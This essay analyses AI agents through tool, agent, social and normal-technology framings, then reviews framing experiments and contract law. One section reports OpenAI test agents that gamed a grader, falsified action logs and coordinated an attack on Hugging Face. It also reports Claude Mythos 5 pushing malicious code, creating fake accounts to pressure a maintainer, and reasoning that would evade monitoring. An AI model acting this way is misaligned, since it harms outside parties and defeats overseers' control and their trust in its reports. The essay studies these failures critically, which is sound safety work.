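METR's best-known measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people attempt a set of software tasks and are paid extra for speed or success. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit. By this measure, GPT-2, released in 2019, could handle tasks of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, could handle tasks of nearly two hours.

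In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Because 31 is still a small sample, an agent that passes about half of those longer tasks could have a true success rate on tasks of that kind anywhere from 32% to 68%.

A time horizon doesn't show how long an agent works unaided, since an agent might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or run for three days and fail. It also doesn't show how long a task people can safely hand over. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and a simplified version gives the chance of success on a task of length t, for an agent with time horizon h, as

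1 / (1 + t/h).

An agent with an eight-hour horizon would complete half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, but it would reach 95% only on tasks shorter than about 25 minutes.

A success rate also doesn't show how the agent succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents in which agents from all the major AI companies misbehaved.

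Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack. They had to rely on other agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages. They often failed to highlight the most important findings, and they made errors that the researchers took some time to catch. The researchers thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of those errors, but no team of people could have read the material in six days. Narayanan describes the same problem in his finding that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability.

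### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that OpenAI launched in July were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw, then retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions made clear that no other route counted. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

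OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they shared a service for installing software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

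The agents quickly found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got their answers. So hundreds of agents tried to deceive the grader. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to learn how the grading worked. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and any agent that had submitted its flag would have passed.

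Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, using the reasoning each had written. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 showed interest in finding solutions to their tasks, 66 wanted access or equipment that the group could share, and 21 wrote about helping their peers. Agents could have several motives, and the researchers had no time to check the labels closely. Many agents also wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this and went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

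A few agents showed restraint. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. But of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had, only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

At least 96 agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader. The researchers found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people, but warned that their AI assistants could have missed some attempts.

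### Mythos 5 and the replays

UK AISI's incident began with a similar exercise, in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs, which used several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

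In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook a real person for a character, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation. When a long task reaches the limit of how much text a model can take in, the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting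 or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack was within the rules and would harm anyone.

After about four additions of facts about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, which reduced the attacks to three of 25 samples.

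The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as a character were often bad. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm this.

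They also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in the models' reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
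| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has the same score as Opus 5.5, but it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. The low scores of the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newest models may behave better in general or only when they suspect a test. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is doubtful too, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that the results from its software were fabricated.

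### The tool reading: faulty set-ups

Under the tool framing, people caused both incidents. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a shared service they could use to contact one another. UK AISI gave agents internet access without telling them not to use it. Both organizations had turned off safeguards that normally come with the models.

This explanation works best for four earlier incidents involving Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Similarly, if a demolition crew knocks down the wrong house because the office gave it the wrong address, the crew has made a terrible mistake, but most of the blame belongs to the office.

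The crew would look worse if it had noticed a family living there. Before attacking Hugging Face, many agents at OpenAI wrote that it was outside their task, and Mythos 5 continued after the researchers had in effect told it that it had the wrong target. Someone who thought of agents as tools would have predicted trouble wherever people gave them too much access or unclear instructions, and that prediction was right about UK AISI's test. But they would not have expected agents to recognise a limit and work around it.

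In the table, operators who set up identical scenarios got attacks in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model, which is another difficulty for the tool framing. A defender of that framing can reasonably call this a manufacturing defect, like worse brakes in one make of car, and this moves much of the responsibility from the operator to the manufacturer. But it fits awkwardly with the idea that a tool's purposes come from its users. Faulty brakes fail to do what the driver wants, whereas these agents pursued the assigned result with great skill, well past the point where the people who assigned it would have wanted them to stop.

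The incidents support the proposal to build tool AI more than they support the description of existing agents as tools. The kind of system Karnofsky described would have reported its plan to a person and waited, and that person could easily have rejected a plan to attack Hugging Face.

### The social technology reading: coordination without intention

Farrell and Shalizi compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which coordinate many people without having intentions of their own. In less than a week, the OpenAI agents built a similar set of institutions that nobody had designed as a whole. When the message board became too crowded to read, an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and others copied it. The agents also developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing proposals. After one agent accidentally impersonated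 another, they began signing important messages cryptographically.

The agents also did some coarse-graining themselves. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag without earning it, because they thought the grader would now reject whatever it submitted. The word summed up an agent's prospects, as a grade summed up a load of grain in Chicago. Agents seeking volunteers for experiments that would probably end the volunteer's run could point out that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run, reasoning that its chances might already be near zero. The grader had no such check, so the label was wrong about every agent. Markets can go wrong in the same way when everyone trades on a price based on a false rumour.

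One agent with a large budget acted as something like a head office for the group. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. This makes the group look more like a bureaucracy than a market, and the social technology framing can fit either equally well.

The framing would have led people to expect trouble from institutions that use AI, and Farrell and Shalizi did bet that such institutions would be harder to control than enthusiasts hope, though they were thinking of ministries. Shalizi's remark about card catalogues going feral would have led a reader not to expect an event like this one. The framing also explains little about Mythos 5, which had no group to join. Even at OpenAI, it explains how many separate efforts combined into an attack that none of the agents had set out to make, but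 it assumes that each agent was already trying to achieve something, just as an explanation of a market assumes traders with goals.

Shanahan's idea of role play adds a little to these explanations. Agents that wrote about "the collective" and asked one another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games, were drawing on stock characters and plots. Role play explains their vocabulary better than it explains their ability to get into another company's computers.

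### The normal technology reading: safeguards that failed

The weeks before the break-in look like the lead-up to an ordinary industrial accident. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June one of them gained full control of the shared software service. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, installed a fresh copy of the service on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the evening of 8 July.

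Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on least privilege could have predicted that giving agents more access than their task required would lead to accidents. The advice also suggests a remedy, much of which UK AISI has adopted by tightening its test environments and adding monitoring. During the incident, the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of discovering it.

The break-in is harder to fit into their chain of causes, in which harm comes only after people deploy AI. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The harm came from OpenAI's testing and reached Hugging Face without the model going through product development or early use.

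The framing also has trouble explaining why the safeguards came under so much pressure. A badly designed sepsis alarm doesn't look for ways around its limits. Suppose each agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a gap in its enclosure. A single agent will almost certainly stay inside. Among 10,000 agents, about ten will find a gap, and the chance that none does is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 22,000. If the ten can tell the others, thousands may get out. A safeguard that is good enough for one agent can therefore be nearly useless against a large group that communicates, which is a possibility that most safety engineering for ordinary machines doesn't have to consider.

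### The agent reading: goals nobody set

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the best-known recent statements of the agent framing in an October 2025 speech, which he published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people to a child who fears the shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. But when we turn on the light, Clark said, we find that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

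Clark's most useful example was a program that researchers at OpenAI, where he then worked, trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark saw no real difference between that program and a language model trained to score well on an imperfect measure of helpfulness.

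The boat's behavior was a good predictor of what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents also pursued a score in a way that defeated the purpose of the exercise. But the boat was a very simple program, and nobody needs to call it a creature to explain the circling. Clark's example supports the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence for calling the result a creature.

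*AI 2027* came closer still. It describes copies of Agent-4 that accept being shut down while their collective gathers resources. In July, individual agents gave up their own runs to get information for the group, and two thirds of the agents in the sample of 100 joined the attack partly to get access or equipment for general use. Bostrom's argument explains why resources would be attractive to agents. The agent framing described the Hugging Face attack in advance better than any of the other framings did.

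It also led people to expect things that didn't happen. The agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as far as the investigators could tell, and one that was coordinating a large part of the research moved on from Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing relevant to the test. The agents were trying to pass the test, which is roughly what OpenAI had asked of them. Helping other agents is a better candidate for a goal that nobody set, but that may also have come from training, because an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had taught agents to collaborate in certain situations.

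A general drive to resist human control should also show up outside hacking tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for it by having four earlier models work as coding assistants on safety research inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part. The agent framing also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of simulated scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, unless the successor was hiding its intentions. The institute can't rule that out but has no direct evidence for it.

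### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time. Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested whether AI systems do this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same problems many times over and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the scatter of its answers around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it has variance. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a score of 0 means all of a model's errors are consistent and 1 means they are all random.

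Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and two of OpenAI's reasoning models on problems that included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the random share of its errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy problems, but not reliably so on hard ones. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

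This counts against the picture of an AI agent that pursues a hidden aim for days, because such an agent would need to be most coherent on long tasks. However, the measure is the share of error that is random, so a model can become more "incoherent" even as both kinds of error shrink. If its bias² falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, for example, the random share rises from 20% to 50%.

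The same arithmetic can be applied to the Mythos 5 replays. Score a run as 1 if the model attacks and 0 if it doesn't, where 0 is the right answer. If it attacks in a share p of runs, the average squared error is p. The consistent part is p² and the random part is p(1 − p), so the random share is

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

With all 16 facts about the maintainer in its summary, Mythos 5 attacked every time, so none of the error was random. With the prohibition added, the attack rate fell to 3/25, and 88% of the error was random. On this task, a model deep into a long run made the same error consistently unless it was expressly forbidden to. Its invalid arguments were also consistent, in that they all supported the same conclusion. The tendency that Hägele and colleagues found is an average over many tasks, and it evidently has important exceptions.

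Groups complicate the matter further, because agents that share their findings can remove many random errors and still keep the errors they have in common. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a problem reduces the random part of the error, and the OpenAI agents did something like this by checking one another's work. When one agent claimed to have found a pattern in the times at which their machines restarted, others soon showed that it was wrong. But the whole group had formed its mistaken idea of the grader from the same paper, and none of the agents corrected it.

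Random errors can still be dangerous, just as a drunk driver can hit someone without planning to. Three unpredictable attacks in 25 runs would be far too many for a company that runs thousands of agents. Unpredictable attacks might also be harder to catch in testing, since an agent could pass a dozen trials and attack in the next.

### Thin agency, thick agency and control

Both incidents are strong evidence of thin agency. Mythos 5 kept looking for another route to its goal when some were closed, and the OpenAI agents pursued theirs for days, dividing up the work and replacing methods that had failed. Thin agency also had effects that can't be explained by the users' purposes, because nobody at OpenAI or UK AISI wanted them.

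The incidents settle very little about thick agency. An agent that writes that its sacrifice would be "altruistic" may have learned from human text what people say in such situations. The replays even make it unclear which beliefs we should attribute to Mythos 5. If we should attribute whatever beliefs best predict behaviour, as Dennett holds, then its answers suggest that it believed the maintainer was real, but its conduct suggests that it believed otherwise or didn't care. This discrepancy shows that asking a model what it thinks is a poor way to find out what it will do, but it doesn't show that there is no mind behind the answers, because people are sometimes inconsistent in this way too.

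For safety, the more urgent question is whether people can control agents without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would not be especially hard. They were right that the necessary measures are familiar, because a properly closed network would have prevented both attacks. But OpenAI had discovered the weakness in its shared service, tried to fix it and lost control again the day after it approved a restart. UK AISI, which exists to test dangerous models, discovered what its agents were doing from unusual data leaving its systems. If organisations with this much expertise can fail to control their agents, then reliable control is hard, even if the necessary measures are easy to describe.

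Alignment also affects how well control works. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident inside Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A better-behaved model also leaves fewer attacks for other safeguards to stop. Suppose a company's controls stop 99% of attempted attacks. If its agents attempt one in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the simulations, 60 attacks would succeed in every 10,000 runs. At Mythos 5.1's rate, one attack would succeed in about 33,000 runs, provided that the model behaves as well when it doesn't suspect a test.

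## Experiments on calling AI a tool or an agent

A newspaper could accurately have reported the attack on Hugging Face under the headline "OpenAI loses control of test software" or "AI agents break into company". If framings are as powerful as people on all sides assume, the two headlines would give readers different ideas of what AI is, whom to blame and what governments should do. Researchers can test this by describing similar systems in different ways to people chosen at random. Such experiments show that wording can change what people think AI is and how they assign credit. They have found much less effect on what people do, and researchers have barely studied the effect on which policies people support.

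### Who earned the money from an AI picture

In October 2018 Christie's auctioned *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by machine learning, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently adapted, received none of it. Christie's had told the public that an AI created the portrait. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) investigated whether language like that changes who people think deserves the credit.

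The main experiment had 320 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read about a picture that adds a ghost to a scene from the news. The ghost is a composite of photographs that thousands of people uploaded to a website. Timmy, a technologist, wrote the software, Alice is the artist, and Casey, a curator, picked the image and took it to auction.

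In the tool version, Alice plans the picture and the software, called ImageBrush, "executes simple commands based on what the artist tells it to do". In the agent version, the software, called SARA, "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from Alice. Some participants then read that the picture had sold for $400,000, and others that a court had imposed a $400,000 fine for breach of copyright. They rated the responsibility of the software and each human involved from 1 to 7, and divided the $400,000 among the humans.

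Participants held SARA more responsible than ImageBrush. They also held Alice less responsible in the agent version and Timmy more so. To see how large these differences are, we can convert the published test statistic t into standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary:

d ≈ 2t/√N.

For Alice's responsibility, t was 3.375 and N was 320, so the effect size (d) is about 0.38. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the tool version would hold Alice more responsible about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. The effect size was about 0.35 for Timmy's responsibility and 0.3 for the software's. The effect on how participants divided the money was larger, at about 0.6 for Alice's share and 0.5 for Timmy's. The shares of the curator and of the people who had uploaded photographs did not change significantly. Participants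 considered Alice the most accountable person in both versions.

In this experiment, humanlike language shifted responsibility from one person to another, whereas its critics often worry that it lets everyone involved blame the machine. Christie's talk of an AI artist may have strengthened Barrat's claim against Obvious, since Barrat's role was closer to Timmy's.

The two stories differ in more than wording. Alice does most of the creative work in the tool version and little in the agent version, so a reader who gives her less money in the agent version may be responding to her smaller contribution rather than to the language. Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had changed the software's behaviour and the language together. Participants also answered straight after reading a short story about invented people. At a real auction they might have heard Barrat's side too, which could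 have weakened the effect of a few agentive phrases.

### Blame for bad medical advice

A later experiment kept the facts much more similar between versions. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, Dr. A.I. generated a recommendation for the cure, and the company that designed the system was more often the subject of the sentences.

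The students gave the AI almost the same responsibility in both versions, an average of 49.9 out of 100 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. Ratings differed far more between students than between versions, with 16 students giving the AI zero and 11 giving it 100.

Petersen and Almor did find that students with little experience of AI blamed it more in the agent version, while students with more experience didn't. If that result holds up, the effect of wording should fade as people get used to AI, but it comes from one small sample and the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.032). The results for the company are harder to interpret. Petersen and Almor concluded from their statistical model that agentive wording reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's average was slightly higher in the agent version (72 compared with 69). I wouldn't rely on these results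 to predict how a jury would react, and the law has its own rules about who pays.

Changing what the AI does has a much larger effect. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes an experiment in which about 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. The AI's rated responsibility rose from 1.99 with low involvement to 4.76 with high involvement on a seven-point scale, while the human's fell from 5.56 to 3.87. The AI's rise was nearly four standard deviations, more than ten times the effect on the software in the art study. People apparently pay attention to who did the work, so an accurate account of what an AI agent did may influence blame more than the noun used for it.

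### Machines, tools and companions

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford looked more directly at what people think AI is. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports their November 2024 experiment on American adults with little knowledge of AI. About three quarters of the 470 participants they kept watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, similar graphics and the same explanation of how models learn from data. The rest watched no video.

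The machine video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The tool video suggested uses, such as summarising text, and gave tips. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including reasoning, having intentions and getting hungry, on a scale from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

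The average rating was 3.37 in the companion group, 2.90 in the tool group, 2.80 in the machine group and 2.89 among people who saw no video. So the companion video raised ratings by about half a point, while the other two barely changed them. This may be because most people already thought of language models as machines or tools, and so learned nothing new about the models' minds from those two videos.

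Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) later divided the answers in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* into three groups. For cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, the companion group averaged 5.00 and everyone else 4.47. For emotional capacities, a group that also included intentions and free will, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. Bodily capacities such as hunger stayed near 1 whichever video people watched. Even after hearing about a friend who truly cares, most viewers rated emotions and intentions near the bottom of the scale. The companion video's effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating its claims.

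The researchers showed the videos to new participants nine months later, in August 2025, and got the same result, but nobody checked whether the first viewers had kept their beliefs. Some evidence suggests that the beliefs are easy to change again. In the second experiment, people who watched the companion video and then used answers from a language model rated its cognitive abilities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for people who gave their ratings before using it. The tool group's ratings fell similarly.

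The companion framing is also an imperfect proxy for the agent framing. Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi has a goal but isn't a companion, and a video about such a machine might raise viewers' ratings of AI's ability to plan but not of its ability to love.

Subtler wording may have no effect on these beliefs. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a study of 529 people, compared news stories that used humanlike metaphors for AI with stories that used computational ones, and found no difference in the mental abilities people attributed to language models. This null result is important because news stories are closer than a purpose-made video to what most people see, but Stone has published it only as a conference poster.

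### Trust, reliance and checking for errors

In the first video experiment, the tool group trusted text written by language models more than the companion group did (4.77 versus 4.31 on a seven-point scale). So people can attribute more of a mind to a system while trusting it less. The tool and machine groups also felt more confident than people who had watched no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

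These differences in trust did not carry over into how often people agreed with the model's answers. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 604 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. Participants chose the same answer as Theta 75.8% of the time if they had seen no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

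The machine video made people more careful about contradictions. Its viewers accepted 57% of the self-contradicting answers, compared with 62% for all participants. This effect is useful if it lasts, but real chatbots contradict themselves much less often than Theta did, and a wrong answer about scuba diving had no consequences for the participants.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) reports two studies that also found no preference for products described in humanlike terms over products described in other terms. Trust depended more on the combination of wording and product type than on wording alone.

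In the most realistic experiment, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 813 managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had helped them write the drafts, others that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the drafts came from a human employee named Alex. The documents were the same in every case.

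On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on any main outcome. The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, differed by less than half a percentage point. A study like this can miss small effects, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, researchers need roughly

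n ≈ 16/d²

people in each group. With about 270 managers per group, this experiment could reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. An effect the size of the one on Alice's share of the money would probably have shown up.

The results differed among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, as 23% of managers in an earlier survey said theirs did. For them, the "AI employee" label lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points from 44% and raised requests for a second review by 22 points from 50%. They also assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. People also hold the AI responsible at a firm with an agent named Kevin, where they ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?", according to a manager quoted in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

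If the same 23% applies to the experiment, only about 60 managers in this subgroup read each description. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points in requests for review, so the 22-point rise needs replication. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while the manager had only recently started using the AI tool. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consulting firm that employs Wiles's co-authors, reports the shifts in responsibility without mentioning that they come from the subgroup.

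Still, the subgroup is the best clue to how long such effects might last. A label that managers see every day, and that their company reinforces with a job title and performance reviews, may matter more than one they read once. Even in this subgroup, Wiles and colleagues found little evidence that the label changed how much decision-making authority managers would give AI.

### Support for regulation

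*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) describes three surveys of 7,867 US adults in 2022 and 2023 that measured support for policies to prevent harm from AI. Some participants first read a message saying that AI is "a computer process" for finding patterns in data, or one about bias in AI. The analysis compared each message with no message, so it doesn't show whether describing AI as a tool rather than an agent changes support for these policies.

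A pilot study with 250 people suggests that such definitions can at least change beliefs. After reading one, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient. But everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group.

Pictures of humanlike AI don't seem to be enough to change people's views on AI policy. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed people in a national sample pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture. The pictures did not by themselves change support for developing, funding or banning AI, but people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. However, those texts were about whether AI will turn out well, and someone can expect good or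 bad results from either a tool or an agent.

### How to test "cultural technology" and "normal technology"

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the phrases "cultural technology" or "normal technology". The tool video is not a substitute for either, because it advised individual users, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" framing is about society.

A proper test of these framings would give everyone the same facts about one AI system, including what it did and who supervised it. One group would then read that AI is best understood as an agent, a second as a tool, a third as a cultural technology and a fourth as a normal technology, while a control group would read only the facts. Half of each framing group would see just the phrase, and the other half would read a paragraph explaining it. This comparison matters most for "normal technology", which many readers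 have taken to mean "mundane". The phrase alone might make people complacent, while the explanation might make them want stronger institutions.

The researchers could write down their predictions for each framing beforehand. Calling AI a "normal technology" should lead people to expect slower change and prefer ordinary regulation to emergency limits. Calling it a "cultural technology" should make them think of the people whose work went into the model. A version of the art study could test the second prediction by checking whether participants give more of the $400,000 to the people who uploaded the photographs. In the original study, their share barely changed when the software was described as an agent instead of a tool.

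The test should also measure how people behave when money is at stake. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) is a good model. 2,234 people played ten rounds for money against opponents labelled as human or AI. The researchers told some players that the group might include AI agents, and others that people might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. All the opponents were really human, so an AI's skill could not explain any difference in play. When the researchers asked afterwards whether players had doubted the AI labels, 9.2% said they had.

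Researchers could test the framings by paying participants to find errors in an AI's work and letting them pay for a second check. They could also measure support for policies by more than stated opinion, by having participants divide a real donation between a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI and one that helps workers and hospitals adapt to it.

Four framings in two forms each, plus the control group, make nine groups. To detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 400 people per group, or 3,600 in all. The most informative part of the study is asking the same questions again a month later, after participants have read other people's headlines about AI. Some participants won't return for this follow-up, so the researchers should recruit more than 3,600.

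## Who is legally responsible when a tool acts on its own

Some participants in those experiments blamed the software, but courts generally can't hold it liable because it has no money to pay damages. Since 1999, US contract law has called software a tool when it acts on someone's behalf, and newer rules on injuries, patents and legal status mostly do the same. Treating software as a tool was easy when programs did only what programmers had specified, but it is harder when an AI agent goes against its instructions.

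Suppose a hotel subscribes to an AI purchasing service and tells the agent to buy 20 bottles of its usual pool chlorine for no more than $400. The agent finds a discount on a brand three times as strong and orders 200 bottles for $2,000, on the grounds that this is better value. The staff pour in the usual amount, and the chlorine burns a guest's skin. The hotel is the user, the company that runs the purchasing service is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer. None of them wanted this order, but the supplier expects to be paid and the guest wants compensation.

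### The electronic agent in contract law

The supplier's claim depends on contract law. In the United States, the main rules for contracts made by software come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program, or other automated means, that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person's review. In their official comments, the commissioners called such an agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and said its user is generally responsible for the results.

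Under the act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it. A contract normally requires intention, and the commissioners found it in a person's decision to program and use the machine. In one of their examples, a computer automatically orders goods when stock runs low. The order counts as the owner's act, as if the owner had typed it, so on this reading the hotel has ordered 200 bottles.

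The hotel may struggle to cancel the order as a mistake. The act lets a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error, provided the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. But this rule covers only errors people make when dealing with someone else's machine. An electronic agent's own errors fall under the general law of mistake, which usually releases the mistaken side only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A supplier that receives an order for 200 bottles may reasonably assume that the hotel is stocking up.

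Treating the program as a tool can be harsher on the hotel than treating it as an employee. When a human buyer exceeds instructions, the order binds the hotel only if the hotel gave the supplier reason to think the buyer had the authority to place it. With a tool, the question of authority doesn't arise, because the tool's output counts as the hotel's own action. The commissioners recognized that treating programs as tools might not always fit. They wrote in 1999 that, within the useful life of the act, programs might learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

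The act gives the hotel no claim against the purchasing service or the developer. Any such claim would depend mainly on the subscription contract, which may limit damages to a few months' fees.

### The United Nations model law

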